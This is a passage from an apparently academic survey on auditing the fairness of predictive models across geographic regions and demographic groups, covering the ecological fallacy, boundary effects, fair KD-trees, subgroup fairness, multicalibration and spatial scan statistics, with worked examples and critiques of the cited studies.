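| 9 census divisions | 0.946 | −0.619 |

The area figures exaggerate a real relationship between race and illiteracy, and they reverse the one between birthplace and illiteracy. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of those born in the country, but immigrants had settled mostly in places where illiteracy was low.

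Robinson explains that an area's percentages depend only on its totals, and many different combinations of individuals produce the same totals. Suppose a district has 100 future repayers, 50 from each group, and a model approves 70 of them. Group B's true positive rate could be anything from 0.4 to 1.0. Segregation narrows this range: if 90 of the 100 belong to group B and the model approves 50, group B's rate must lie between 0.44 and 0.56.

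Robinson also derived how the correlations fit together. Let $r$ be the correlation among all individuals, $r_e$ the correlation among area percentages and $r_w$ the average correlation among individuals within areas. For two characteristics $X$ and $Y$, let $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ be the shares of their variance that lie between areas. Robinson's equation, rearranged, is

$$r=\eta_X\eta_Y\,r_e+\sqrt{(1-\eta_X^2)(1-\eta_Y^2)}\;r_w.$$

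Merging areas makes the remaining areas more alike, so $\eta_X$ and $\eta_Y$ fall. It also makes each area more mixed internally, so $r_w$ rises. The fall in $\eta_X$ and $\eta_Y$ raises $r_e$, while the rise in $r_w$ lowers it, and Robinson found that the first effect is usually larger. As regions grow, an auditor with only district data may therefore see smaller gaps between places but a stronger apparent link between those gaps and race.

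Comparing Hillside and Riverside can mislead in the same way. If the two groups have equally many future repayers, group B makes up 20% of them in Hillside, where the rate is 0.90, and 80% in Riverside, where it is 0.50. A straight line through those two points predicts a rate of 0.37 for a district with only group B and 1.03 for one with only group A, which is impossible because a rate can't exceed 1. The implied gap of 0.67 is nearly three times the true citywide gap.

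ProPublica's investigation of car insurance faced this objection. According to *B-Fair*, which reanalyses the Chicago data, ProPublica reported that 33 of 34 Illinois insurers charged at least 10% more on average in mostly minority ZIP codes than in mostly white ones with comparable risk. The reporters acknowledged that comparing ZIP codes left them open to the ecological fallacy, and an industry rebuttal criticised their choice of areas. *B-Fair* replaces the "minority" and "white" labels with a smooth map of the probability that a resident belongs to a minority, and estimates a difference of 11–12% of the median premium. The result depends less on where the line between the two kinds of area is drawn, but the objection still applies because the underlying data are ZIP-code averages.

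It applies more to the risk figures than to the prices, however. The risk measure was the average amount insurers paid in claims per insured car in the area, which may differ from a careful driver's risk. The quotes were all for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, no violations and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Insurers do not explicitly use race, so a Black and a white driver with that profile in the same ZIP code would get the same quote, and a comparison of quotes within ZIP codes would find no racial gap, as in the first example.

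An experiment can avoid part of the problem. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) audits mortgage decisions by large language models. It has no data on applicants' race, so it uses the racial composition of their census tracts instead. The researchers keep an applicant's finances fixed and vary the neighbourhood's demographic context. This can show whether a model reacts to the neighbourhood, but not whether Black and white applicants from the same tract fare differently in practice.

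### Comparing people within places or across them

In the first example, the citywide gap is 0.24 and the gap within each district is zero. Both figures are correct, but people disagree about which one matters.

Comparing people only with their neighbours removes every difference that comes from where they live. This is reasonable if location is a legitimate factor in the decision, but a serious mistake if the discrimination works through location. In *redlining*, lenders and insurers systematically refused service to residents of particular neighbourhoods because of their race. If a lender refused everyone in a Black neighbourhood, including its few white residents, a comparison within that neighbourhood would show no racial gap.

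Both figures matter under US anti-discrimination law. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. *Disparate impact*, as *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) explains, arises when a policy that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group, unless the policy serves a legitimate business need that the company couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The paper gives the example of credit decisions that depend on ZIP codes. Under that test, the gap of 0.24 would be evidence of harm to group B. The absence of a gap within districts would show that the harm comes through location, and the bank would then have to justify its use of location. A gap between neighbours, as in the second example, would instead raise suspicion of disparate treatment.

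Saxena and colleagues argue that auditors should not treat location as neutral. Removing race from a model's inputs doesn't help much when ZIP codes carry the same information. Adjusting for income doesn't make neighbourhoods comparable either. They cite research finding that Black families earning at least $100,000 a year tend to live in neighbourhoods as disadvantaged as those of the average white family earning $30,000 or less. They also dispute that people choose where they live and are therefore responsible for it. Many low-income families with housing vouchers can't move because landlords turn them away. US courts have counted a characteristic as immutable when people cannot reasonably change it, and Saxena and colleagues say a home address should count as immutable for these families.

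They propose protecting race and location jointly where lenders or insurers have a record of discriminating by location. Two otherwise similar applicants should get similar decisions regardless of their race or location. The bank would fail this standard in the first example because applicants who would repay do worse in Riverside than in Hillside, and in the second because neighbours from different groups are treated differently.

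*B-Fair* summarises a related paper, *Legally-Compliant Spatial Fairness Framework* (2025), as separating outcomes that depend on where people live from those that specifically affect legally protected groups. If half of each group in the first example lived in each district, Riverside's rate would still be 0.40 lower than Hillside's, but both groups would have a citywide rate of 0.70. Riverside residents could still complain about how the bank treats their district, but not about a racial disparity.

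Jafta and colleagues argue against protecting location in general with the example of flood insurance, where location measures a real risk. Saxena and colleagues partly agree, and reject deleting ZIP codes altogether because a ZIP code can carry information that a mortgage lender may legitimately use, such as local crime rates.

Yet Jafta and colleagues also find that allowing for differences between places makes unfairness harder to detect. In simulated cities with an unfair system, an audit that allowed for broad regional variation detected the unfairness 46.6% of the time. One that allowed for finer local variation detected it only 14.6% of the time, because a detailed enough map of legitimate differences also captures where the protected group lives. Their own measure has the opposite weakness to a comparison of neighbours, because it counts a difference in outcome only when two people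 live in areas with different demographic make-up. It would therefore flag the first example and miss the second.

The gap "within places" also depends on how large the places are. If the smallest region in an auditor's data contains both Hillside and Riverside, the whole 0.24 counts as a gap between neighbours. With finer data, it would count as a difference between places. A bank that wants to blame geography therefore has a reason to prefer small areas, while large ones suit a critic who wants to show unequal treatment of neighbours. Very small areas may contain only one of the groups, which makes the comparison impossible.

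Whether Riverside's lower approval rate among people who would repay is unfair depends partly on its cause. The bank might have poorer information about Riverside's residents, which better data might fix. The gap could also arise when the scores are well calibrated. If a smaller share of people in Riverside repay, scores there tend to be lower, and a larger share of those who would repay fall below a cut-off that the bank applies everywhere. Few people would call the first cause fair, but the second is harder to judge, particularly if past discrimination is why fewer people repay.

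S. V. Subramanian, Nancy Krieger and colleagues reanalysed Robinson's data and concluded that correlations among individuals, like correlations among areas, are not enough to explain individual outcomes. Harvard Medical School reports that Krieger thinks researchers need both the individual and the context. For an audit of two groups in two districts, that means publishing all four rates and the number of people behind each, since no single gap can replace them.

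### Merging demographic categories

US health records often merge Chinese and Indian patients into one category, "Asian", much as a city report merges many neighbourhoods into one district. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, tested whether such broad categories hide differences in how well medical risk scores work.

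The researchers used about 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients to the emergency department of one Boston hospital. Patients reported their own race, some in detail and others only broadly. The 26 detailed groups were nested inside four coarse ones: Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino and White. The researchers evaluated two established clinical scores and three logistic regressions of their own, each trained on 64 inputs to predict a different outcome.

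- Hospitalisation followed about 45% of visits.
- A critical outcome, meaning death in hospital or a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, followed about 6%.
- A return to the emergency department within 72 hours followed about 3%.

For each outcome, they calculated the false positive rate, the false negative rate and two measures of how well a score ranks patients, the AUROC and the AUPRC. The AUROC is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. The AUPRC summarises the share of flagged patients who have the outcome.

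In 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, the regressions' performance varied more among the detailed groups within a coarse category than among the four coarse categories, sometimes more than twice as much. For example, Brazilian patients, whom the dataset classifies as White, had a significantly lower AUPRC than White patients as a whole for all three outcomes.

Small groups produce noisier estimates, which could make the detailed groups look more varied than they are. Movva and colleagues therefore randomly sampled the coarse groups down until their average size matched that of the detailed groups. The variation between coarse groups was still lower in the same nine combinations. This check probably accounts for too little of the noise, because it matches only the average size, and the smallest groups add a disproportionate amount. Cuban patients, for example, made only 779 visits,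 compared with 13,913 by Puerto Rican patients, and at the overall rate about 23 of those 779 would have led to a return visit. The significance tests for individual groups, corrected for the number of comparisons, are firmer evidence of real differences.

Part of the variation reflects how often each group has the outcome. The AUPRC tends to be lower where an outcome is rarer, even for a score that ranks patients equally well. Brazilian patients were less likely to be admitted than White patients overall, and they had more false negatives and fewer false positives, as a common cut-off would produce. But outcome rates can't explain all of the variation, since the AUROC also differed significantly between detailed groups and showed no correlation with outcome rates. The link between symptoms and outcomes also differed between detailed groups. For hospitalisation and critical outcomes, a regression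 that let each detailed group have its own coefficients fitted significantly better in all four coarse categories.

Merging demographic groups affects false positive and false negative rates exactly as merging places does, because the merged group's rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates. AUROC behaves differently because, in a merged group, it also depends on comparisons between patients from different subgroups. Suppose a score gives everyone in one subgroup 0.2 and everyone in another 0.6, and the outcome is more common in the second. The score cannot rank patients within either subgroup, so each has an AUROC of 0.5, but the merged group's AUROC is higher. Merging can therefore make a score look better at ranking patients than it is within any of the subgroups.

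The study covers a single hospital, and most Black and White patients gave only a coarse category, so the researchers had to treat those two categories as detailed groups. Even so, it gives an auditor reason to doubt that a model works equally well for everyone in a district or city just because the gap between broad racial categories is small. Dividing people by both detailed group and place soon leaves too little data in each subgroup. For example, the Korean patients in the Boston study made 774 visits. Spread evenly over 20 districts, that would be about 39 visits per district, with roughly one return to the emergency department in each.

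## How the placing of boundaries changes the verdict

An auditor who merges districts into larger regions has to decide where the new boundaries go, and that decision alone can change the verdict. In the four-district city, pairing District 1 with District 2 and District 3 with District 4 removed every gap. Pairing District 1 with District 3 and District 2 with District 4 leaves a gap of 0.15 in each region. Both maps have two regions with 200 future repayers each, so scale can't explain the difference.

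### Separating boundaries from scale

The only other way to form two pairs is to join districts that touch only at a corner, so few auditors would use it.

| Pairing | True positive rates | Average absolute gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 0.75, 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 0.85, 0.55 | 0.15 |

The three results average about 0.07, compared with 0.15 for the separate districts. An auditor can treat this drop as the scale effect, because it is the drop to expect from pairing districts without regard to their errors. The spread of results around 0.07 is the boundary effect. Here the spread is as wide as it can be, since merging can't raise the average gap above 0.15 or lower it below zero, and different pairings produce both extremes. A real city has too many possible maps to list, but an auditor can look at the spread across many random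 maps with the same number of regions.

A boundary can also hide a disparity by splitting the cluster where it occurs. On the map of 52 people in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, 24 people receive a positive decision, but only a tenth of those in one cluster do. Suppose the cluster has ten people, and an auditor splits the map into halves of 26 with five of the ten in each. One half could have the cluster's single positive decision and 11 others, and the other half the remaining 12. Both halves would then have a rate of 12/26, the same as the whole map, and comparing them would not reveal the cluster's gap of 0.36 from that rate. Administrative boundaries can split a cluster like this by accident.

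### What researchers mean by gerrymandering

A party gerrymanders when it redraws electoral districts to gain an advantage from the same votes. The equivalent in an audit is to choose the boundaries after seeing the model's errors. In the four-district city, a bank that wanted a clean report would choose the northern and southern halves, and a critic would choose the western and eastern halves.

The curves around Champ-de-Mars and Montmartre fall as the region around each place grows. Fernandes Machado and colleagues say this highlights the issue of gerrymandering, but nobody drew those regions to hide anything. They conclude that disparities depend on a region's shape as well as its size. However, they didn't compare differently drawn regions of the same size around the same place, so the curves can't show the effect of boundary placement.

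*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) uses "gerrymandering" to mean a pattern in a model's decisions. In its example, a population is evenly divided by race and sex, and a model gives a positive decision only to Black men and white women. Half of each sex and half of each race get a positive decision, but every Black man gets one and no Black woman does. Kearns and colleagues say that this can happen intentionally or by accident, and they found similar violations when they applied standard training methods to real data. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, also uses the word for manipulating predictions, and credits a 2012 paper by Dwork and colleagues with noticing the problem.

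Their example also applies to a map. Suppose a model approves every future repayer in Districts 1 and 4 and none in Districts 2 and 3. The northern, southern, western and eastern halves of the city all have a true positive rate of 0.50. An auditor who compared north with south and east with west would find no gap, although every district's rate differs from the citywide rate by 0.50.

Fixing the boundaries before anyone sees the errors stops an auditor or a company from choosing a convenient map, but it does nothing about errors that happen to cancel within the fixed regions. An auditor can find those only by checking more regions or smaller ones. Checking every conceivable group would not work because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, a critic could then accuse any imperfect model of being unfair to the group of people it got wrong.

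### Scoring a model over many partitions

Xie and colleagues propose scoring a model over a whole distribution of partitions instead of one. Let $F_a$ be the model's performance in region $a$, $|P|$ the number of regions in partition $P$, and $E_P$ the average regional performance of an ordinary model, whose training ignored fairness. With absolute differences, the unfairness on one partition is

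$$D(P)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{a\in P}\bigl|F_a-E_P\bigr|.$$

The overall score is the weighted average

$$\bar D=\sum_P \pi(P)\,D(P),$$

where $\pi(P)$ is the weight of each partition and the weights add up to 1. Using the ordinary model's performance as the target prevents a model that is equally bad everywhere from getting a good score.

In the four-district city, an auditor could give equal weight to three ways of dividing the city, into northern and southern halves, into western and eastern halves, and into the four separate districts. With true positive rates as the measure of performance and the citywide rate as the target, the score is (0 + 0.15 + 0.15)/3 = 0.10. The auditor can also look at the three results separately and see that only one is zero.

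The choice of weights can still be used to manipulate the score. If the northern and southern halves had a weight of 0.8 and the other two maps 0.1 each, the score would be only 0.03. The score also depends on the mix of scales, because coarse partitions tend to have smaller gaps. Grid cells of equal area can contain very different numbers of people, which makes an average over grids harder to interpret.

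Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a neural network that identifies crops from satellite images of about 6,700 square kilometres of California's Central Valley. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines how often the model is right when it identifies a crop with how much of that crop it finds. Two training runs of the same model had almost identical overall F1 scores, 0.573 and 0.572, but different patterns of local error.

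The researchers divided the area into grids with one to five rows and one to five columns, which gives 24 partitions when the undivided area is left out. They continued training the ordinary model, choosing one partition at a time and giving more weight to regions where performance was below target. For comparison, they trained two other models, each using a single partition. The table shows the sum of $D(P)$ over all 24 partitions. The usual weighted F1 gives common crops more weight, while the unweighted version counts every class equally.

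| Partitions used in fairness training | Overall weighted F1 | Summed deviation, weighted F1 | Summed deviation, unweighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.572 | 1.379 | 0.906 |
| One row, four columns | 0.576 | 1.356 | 0.627 |
| Four rows, one column | 0.542 | 1.355 | 0.685 |
| All 24 | 0.573 | 1.094 | 0.549 |

With weighted F1, training over all 24 partitions reduced the total deviation by 21% and left overall performance almost unchanged. For an average partition, the typical regional deviation fell from about 0.057 to 0.046. The largest deviation fell from about 0.16 to 0.13, so the worst regions improved only modestly.

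Training on one partition reduced the total for weighted F1 by less than 2%, even though the total includes that partition. With unweighted F1, training on one partition achieved 62% to 78% of the improvement from training on all 24. Fairness on one map can therefore partly carry over to others, but how much depends on the measure.

The researchers evaluated the models on the same 24 grids they used for training, so the results don't show whether the improvement would hold for irregular boundaries such as those of counties or farming districts. The test locations were a random sample from the same area, so many were probably close to training locations. The results tables give one figure per method, without a range over repeated runs.

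If every small cell has the same true positive rate, so does every larger region made from those cells. This doesn't hold exactly for F1, which isn't a simple average of regional values, but it suggests that training on the finest grids alone should be enough. When Xie and colleagues used only finer grids, training had difficulty converging and results were worse at both fine and coarse scales.

*Learning with Location-based Fairness* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, adds a test on maps of palm oil plantations in Indonesia and shortens training by grouping partitions that behave similarly and sampling from the groups. *PROMIS* (2025) instead adjusts a trained model's predictions, without needing the training data, to reduce a measure of unfairness designed to resist gerrymandering.

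*B-Fair* compares pairs of people instead of using partitions, so no boundary affects the comparison. It removes the part of each person's qualifications that varies smoothly with location. It then gives each pair a weight of $e^{-d^2/h^2}$, where $d$ is the remaining difference in their qualifications, so similar pairs count most. The analyst still has to choose $h$, which determines how similar two people must be to count as peers.

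### Bias on a partition nobody checked

A model can also be fair on the partitions an auditor checks and biased on another. In *Sailing in the Location-Based Fairness-Bias Sphere* (2022), He, Xie and colleagues deliberately trained crop-mapping models to behave this way. The models had low unfairness on one to four checked grids and more bias on a different grid, while their overall F1 stayed close to an ordinary model's. An auditor who looked only at overall F1 and the checked grids would have had little reason to suspect bias.

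Checking more grids made it harder for bias to go undetected. When He and colleagues required fairness on two to four grids, the bias on the remaining grid was sometimes lower than in the ordinary model, because the grids overlap and improving fairness on one can improve it on another.

Counting the constraints helps explain both results. Suppose a city is a grid of 16 equally populated cells, each with its own true positive rate. If an auditor finds that all four rows match the citywide rate, this fixes four averages. Checking the four columns fixes only three more, because the rows already determine the citywide average. The 16 rates must therefore satisfy seven constraints, which leaves nine independent ways for them to vary without changing any row or column average. A real model may not be able to produce all of these patterns, but passing both checks doesn't rule them out.

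According to *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, someone who sets an audit's rules after seeing the outcomes could tune them to produce any verdict. That is a reason to settle the rules, including the boundaries, in advance. But a developer who knows the boundaries can tune the model to them. An auditor could guard against both problems by publishing the procedure for drawing boundaries in advance, then drawing them at random only after the developer has submitted the model.

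### The fair KD-tree

Shaham and colleagues redraw the neighbourhoods. Their method builds on the KD-tree, a standard way to divide a map. It cuts the map in two with a straight line, then cuts each part in two at right angles to the previous line, and so on. An ordinary KD-tree places each cut at the median, so both sides contain the same number of people. After $h$ rounds there are up to $2^h$ regions.

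The *fair KD-tree* chooses its cuts according to a model's calibration errors:

1. Train a model and record its score for each person.
2. In each region, try every grid line as a possible cut, choose the one with the lowest value of the split rule below, and repeat the process on both sides.
3. Replace each person's location in the data with their new region, and retrain the model.

Let $D_L$ be the number of positive outcomes to the left of a possible cut minus the sum of the scores there, and let $D_R$ be the same quantity on the right. The split rule chooses the cut that minimises

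$$z=\Bigl|\,|D_L|-|D_R|\,\Bigr|.$$

A second version, the iterative fair KD-tree, retrains the model after every round of cuts instead of only at the end. With ten rounds, it took 189 seconds, compared with 102 for the basic version.

Shaham and colleagues tested both versions on the Los Angeles and Houston school data with three types of model. Both versions had much lower ENCE (the average calibration error over regions) than alternatives including an ordinary KD-tree and the method of Xie and colleagues. The advantage grew with the number of regions. Accuracy followed a similar pattern for all methods, and overall calibration was comparable. The comparison with Xie and colleagues' method is somewhat uneven, because they designed it to equalise performance measures such as F1, not calibration.

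### What the split rule rewards

The split rule doesn't directly minimise ENCE. Suppose a strip has four blocks of 100 people each, and the numbers of positive outcomes in the blocks differ from the sums of the scores by +10, −4, +10 and −4.

| Cut after | $D_L$ | $D_R$ | $z$ | ENCE over the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | +10 | +2 | 8 | 0.03 |
| Block 2 | +6 | +6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Block 3 | +16 | −4 | 12 | 0.05 |

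The rule picks the middle cut, so each side combines a block where the scores are too low with one where they are too high. ENCE is 0.03 over these two regions, compared with 0.07 over the four separate blocks.

Whenever a region has an overall error, the rule favours cuts that leave opposite errors merged. If the two sides err in opposite directions, $z$ equals the absolute value of the region's total error, $|D_L+D_R|$. If they err in the same direction, $z$ is smaller.

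When the total error is zero, $z$ is zero for every cut, so the rule cannot rank them. This happens with the lending model that gives everyone in the four-district city a 0.70 chance of repaying. Cutting the city into northern and southern halves gives errors of 0 and 0, while cutting it into western and eastern halves gives +30 and −30. ENCE is zero for the north–south cut and 0.15 for the east–west cut, but $z$ is zero for both. A logistic regression's errors nearly cancel out over its training data, so the rule's first cut may be close to arbitrary.

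### Better predictions or different groups

Part of the fair KD-tree's advantage may come from changing the groups over which the researchers measure ENCE. In the lending example, replacing the western and eastern halves with northern and southern ones removes all the measured error without changing any scores.

Retraining can bring a real improvement, but the map with the lowest ENCE isn't always the best one to retrain on. Suppose the bank adds an input to the model showing whether each applicant lives in the north or the south. In both halves 70% of applicants repay, so the input doesn't help predict repayment, and the scores remain wrong by 0.10 or 0.20 in every district. If the input instead shows whether applicants live in the west or the east, the model can learn to give scores of 0.85 and 0.55. ENCE over the four districts then falls from 0.15 to 0.05. The map that initially looked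 worse produces the better model because the errors within each of its regions are in the same direction, so a regional adjustment can reduce them.

An auditor can separate the two sources of improvement by applying the old scores to the new map. Let $E(S,P)$ be the ENCE of scores $S$ over partition $P$, with 0 for the original scores and map and 1 for the new ones. Then

$$E(S_0,P_0)-E(S_1,P_1)=\bigl[E(S_0,P_0)-E(S_0,P_1)\bigr]+\bigl[E(S_0,P_1)-E(S_1,P_1)\bigr].$$

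The first bracket is the change from redrawing the regions, and the second is the change from retraining. In the lending example with northern and southern halves, the first is 0.15 and the second is zero. A simpler test is to compare the old and new scores on a partition that neither method produced, such as census tracts.

Shaham and colleagues report neither comparison. Similar accuracy and overall calibration don't rule out large local errors that cancel within the new regions. The number of regions that contain schools may also differ between the two kinds of tree. With ten rounds of cuts, a tree can have up to 1,024 regions, but there were only 1,153 schools in Los Angeles and 966 in Houston. An ordinary KD-tree spreads the schools evenly, at about one per region. The fair KD-tree's rule doesn't require equal numbers on both sides of a cut, so it could leave some regions empty and put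 many schools in others. Its ENCE could then be lower partly because the schools are in fewer, larger groups.

The objection is therefore plausible, but how much of the gain it explains is unknown. Some of the gain may well be real, since retraining lets the model correct its errors in regions where they share a direction. Cyrus Shahabi, who helped develop the fair KD-tree, later co-wrote the position paper by Saxena and colleagues, which recommends reporting how fairness results vary under several plausible sets of boundaries. Applying that check to the fair KD-tree would show how much of its advantage remains when fairness is measured on boundaries drawn by other methods.

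## Searching for unfair regions of any size

An auditor who doesn't want the verdict to depend on one map can search many overlapping regions for the one that the model treats most differently. But among thousands of regions, some will have large gaps by chance, and the auditor also needs a way to rank a large gap in a tiny region against a small gap in a large one. Computer science research on subgroup fairness and multicalibration deals with both problems by giving small groups little or no weight. Epidemiologists, who search maps for clusters of disease, use the spatial scan statistic, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a region as unusual as the one found.

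### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues define *subgroup fairness* for a whole family of groups, which may overlap. Let $\alpha_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population, and let $\beta_g$ be the absolute difference between its rate of positive decisions and everyone's. A model is fair up to a tolerance $\gamma$ if

$$\alpha_g\,\beta_g\le\gamma\quad\text{for every group } g \text{ in the family.}$$

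In the version for false positive rates, $\alpha_g$ counts only members whose true outcome is negative.

The auditor chooses the family of groups in advance, such as every rectangle on a map or every combination of a list of personal characteristics. The data needed grows much more slowly than the number of groups. With $d$ yes-or-no characteristics there are $2^d$ groups, but the sample needed to measure all their scores to a given precision grows only in proportion to $d$. Going from ten characteristics to twenty raises the number of groups from about a thousand to about a million, but only about doubles the data needed.

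Finding the worst group can take far more computation. Suppose a bank approves half of all applicants but 80% of those in a group that makes up a fifth of the population. Guessing "approved" for every member of the group and "refused" for everyone else will be right 62% of the time. Finding an unfair group therefore amounts to finding a simple rule that predicts the model's decisions better than chance. Computer scientists call this task *weak agnostic learning*, and it is hard even for simple kinds of rule, such as "renters who are over 60 and female". Kearns and colleagues used this equivalence to prove that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always find the unfair groups in a reasonable time.

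The proof concerns the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often find good rules in real data. Kearns and colleagues, for example, used linear regression to audit groups defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime.

Kearns and colleagues train a fair model through a game between two programs, a learner and an auditor. The learner produces a model, and the auditor finds the group with the largest fairness violation. The learner then retrains with an extra penalty for errors on that group, and the process repeats. In the version they implemented, each program responds to the average of the other's past choices. The result is a mixture of models, and the system picks one at random for each decision.

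The computation is often easier on a map than the theorem suggests. A grid of 100 by 50 cells contains about 6.4 million rectangles, and a computer can check them one at a time.

### What weighting by size does

A region with 1% of the people and a gap of 40 percentage points scores 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004. A region with half the people and a gap of 0.8 percentage points gets the same score. In the Paris data, an average IRIS area has 13 of about 11,500 sales, so it could never score above about 0.001, however large its gap.

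Kearns and colleagues include the weight because nobody can estimate a tiny group's rate reliably. But the weight lowers a small group's score even when there are plenty of data. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of a model that makes a positive decision for 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is a share $p$ of the population, its score is $0.7\,p(1-p)$. The score is 0.175 when the groups are equally large and 0.007 when the minority is 1% of the population, although each member of the minority has the same 10% chance of a positive decision in both cases.

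The weighting also reverses the usual effect of merging. Suppose the rates in the four-district city are approval rates and each district has the same number of applicants. District 1 scores 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.050 and District 3 scores 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, while the western half, which combines them, scores 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. In general, the signed scores of separate areas add up, so merging areas with gaps in the same direction always raises the score. If any collection of districts can count as a region, the worst region is all the districts above the average, or all those below it, and its score is half the average absolute gap across the districts. Such a search therefore adds no information to the district figures, and its result includes all their sampling noise.

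*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) interprets the weighted score as a measure of dependence. Suppose a bank approves half of all applicants, but only 10% of those in a region with 1% of the applicants. The region's approved applicants then make up 0.1% of all applicants. They would make up 0.5% if approval had nothing to do with region, and the difference is the 0.004 above. The score is a sensible measure of how much a region contributes to unfairness across the city, but not of what its residents experience. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) also warns that the measure may not protect small groups that a model treats very unfairly.

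Other definitions remove the discount. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* proposes *differential fairness*, which limits the ratio between any two groups' chances of each outcome. In its example the ratio is 8 for positive decisions, whatever the size of the minority. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) instead allows gaps above a chosen limit for at most a chosen share of the population. A regulator could require that no more than 1% of residents live in regions with a gap above 0.10. Both approaches bring back the upward bias that sampling noise causes in small groups, so an auditor who uses either one has to correct for noise.

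### Calibration in many groups at once

*Multicalibration* applies the same idea to calibration. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, but each must contain at least a chosen minimum share of the population.

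Their training method looks for a group and a score at which the predictions are wrong, corrects those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more errors above the tolerance. This can work even when no group in the family is a single district. The lending model, for example, gives everyone in the four-district city a 0.70 chance of repaying. Suppose the family contains only the city's northern, southern, western and eastern halves.

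1. The northern and southern halves need no correction, because 70% of people repay in each.
2. In the western half 85% repay, and in the eastern half 55% do, so the method changes the scores there to 0.85 and 0.55.
3. The method checks the northern half again, now one score at a time. Its residents with a score of 0.85 all live in District 1, where 90% repay. Those with a score of 0.55 live in District 2, where 50% repay. The method corrects both scores, and then does the same in the southern half.

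All four districts now have the right score. The method succeeds because it checks each score separately and because the halves overlap.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that learning a multicalibrated model is as hard as weak agnostic learning, as Kearns and colleagues found for auditing. They also proved that multicalibration sacrifices almost no accuracy, and that large corrections improve it. Subgroup fairness has no such guarantee. In their example, a forecaster gives each of 10 winter days a rain probability of 0.8 in one city and 0.2 in another, and it rains on exactly 8 days in the first city and 2 in the second. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet dry days in the first city have a much higher forecast probability of rain than dry days in the second. The forecaster would therefore violate a rule that requires equal treatment of days with the same outcome, although nobody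 could have known in advance which days would be dry.

Small regions remain a problem. Under Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound, reducing the minimum group size to a tenth increases the data needed by a factor of about 32. Later work often drops the minimum but weights each group's error by its size. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines the error as the largest size-weighted ECE of any group, so a region with 1% of the people and an ECE of 0.40 again scores 0.004.

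The same paper determines how much data multicalibration needs. For a target error $\varepsilon$, the number of samples grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for calibration over the whole population. Halving the target error therefore takes about eight times as much data instead of four. This difference disappears if the number of groups stays fixed as the target error shrinks. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) extends the result to infinite families of groups with limited complexity, which would include all the circles or rectangles on a map.

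### The spatial scan statistic

In *Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (2023), Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues adapted a test that Martin Kulldorff published in 1997. They wanted an audit to show whether a model treats places differently and, if so, where. Their basic version tests demographic parity in five steps.

1. List the candidate regions, such as grid cells or squares of many sizes. They may overlap.
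2. For each region, compare two hypotheses. Under the first, everyone has the same chance of a positive decision. Under the second, the chance inside the region differs from the chance outside.
3. Calculate how much better the second hypothesis fits the data, and keep the highest value found in any region.
4. Simulate many fair worlds. Everyone keeps their location, but the computer draws each decision at random with the overall rate as its probability. Scan each simulated world in the same way and record its highest value.
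5. Rank the real value among the simulated ones. If it is the $k$th highest of $w$ values, including itself, the p-value is $k/w$.

The measure of fit in step 3 is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Suppose $n$ of the $N$ people live in the region, and let $r_{\text{in}}$, $r_{\text{out}}$ and $r$ be the rates inside, outside and overall. Then

$$\Lambda=n\,K(r_{\text{in}},r)+(N-n)\,K(r_{\text{out}},r),\qquad K(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

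The function $K$ is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. The formula multiplies $K$ by the number of people, so the same gap gives a larger value when there are more people.

This differs from weighting a gap by group size, as the subgroup fairness score does. Suppose a region has 1% of the people and a positive rate of 10%, compared with 50% overall. Its subgroup fairness score is 0.004 however large the dataset is, but $\Lambda$ rises from about 3.7 with 1,000 people in the dataset to about 37 with 10,000. More data can therefore help the scan find a small region even though the region's weighted score stays the same.

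Step 4 corrects for the search. If an auditor tested 5,000 cells separately at a significance level of 0.005, a fair model would produce about 25 false alarms. The scan instead compares the real maximum with the maximum found by the same search in each fair world, so the chance of even one false alarm is about 0.005. Every other region whose value exceeds the same cut-off also counts as significant.

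A small p-value means that a fair model would rarely produce a region this unusual, so the auditor should reject the hypothesis that the model is fair. Sacharidis and colleagues reverse this rule in one sentence of their paper, where they call the model fair when the p-value is *below* the significance level. They repeat the mistake in their conference slides but interpret their own experiments correctly.

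To test true positive rates instead, the auditor runs the same scan on people whose true outcome is positive. To test equalized odds, the auditor also runs a second scan on people whose true outcome is negative.

### Mortgage decisions in the United States

Sacharidis and colleagues applied the scan to 206,418 mortgage applications that Bank of America approved or refused in 2021. The bank approved 127,286 of them, or 62%. The data give each applicant's census tract, and the researchers placed each application at the centre of its tract.

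They first divided the country into a grid of 100 by 50 cells, of which 59 were significant at the 0.005 level. The test's strongest evidence of unfairness came from a cell in northern California, where the bank approved 84% of almost 8,000 applications. That approval rate is unusually high, and the test looks for differences in either direction.

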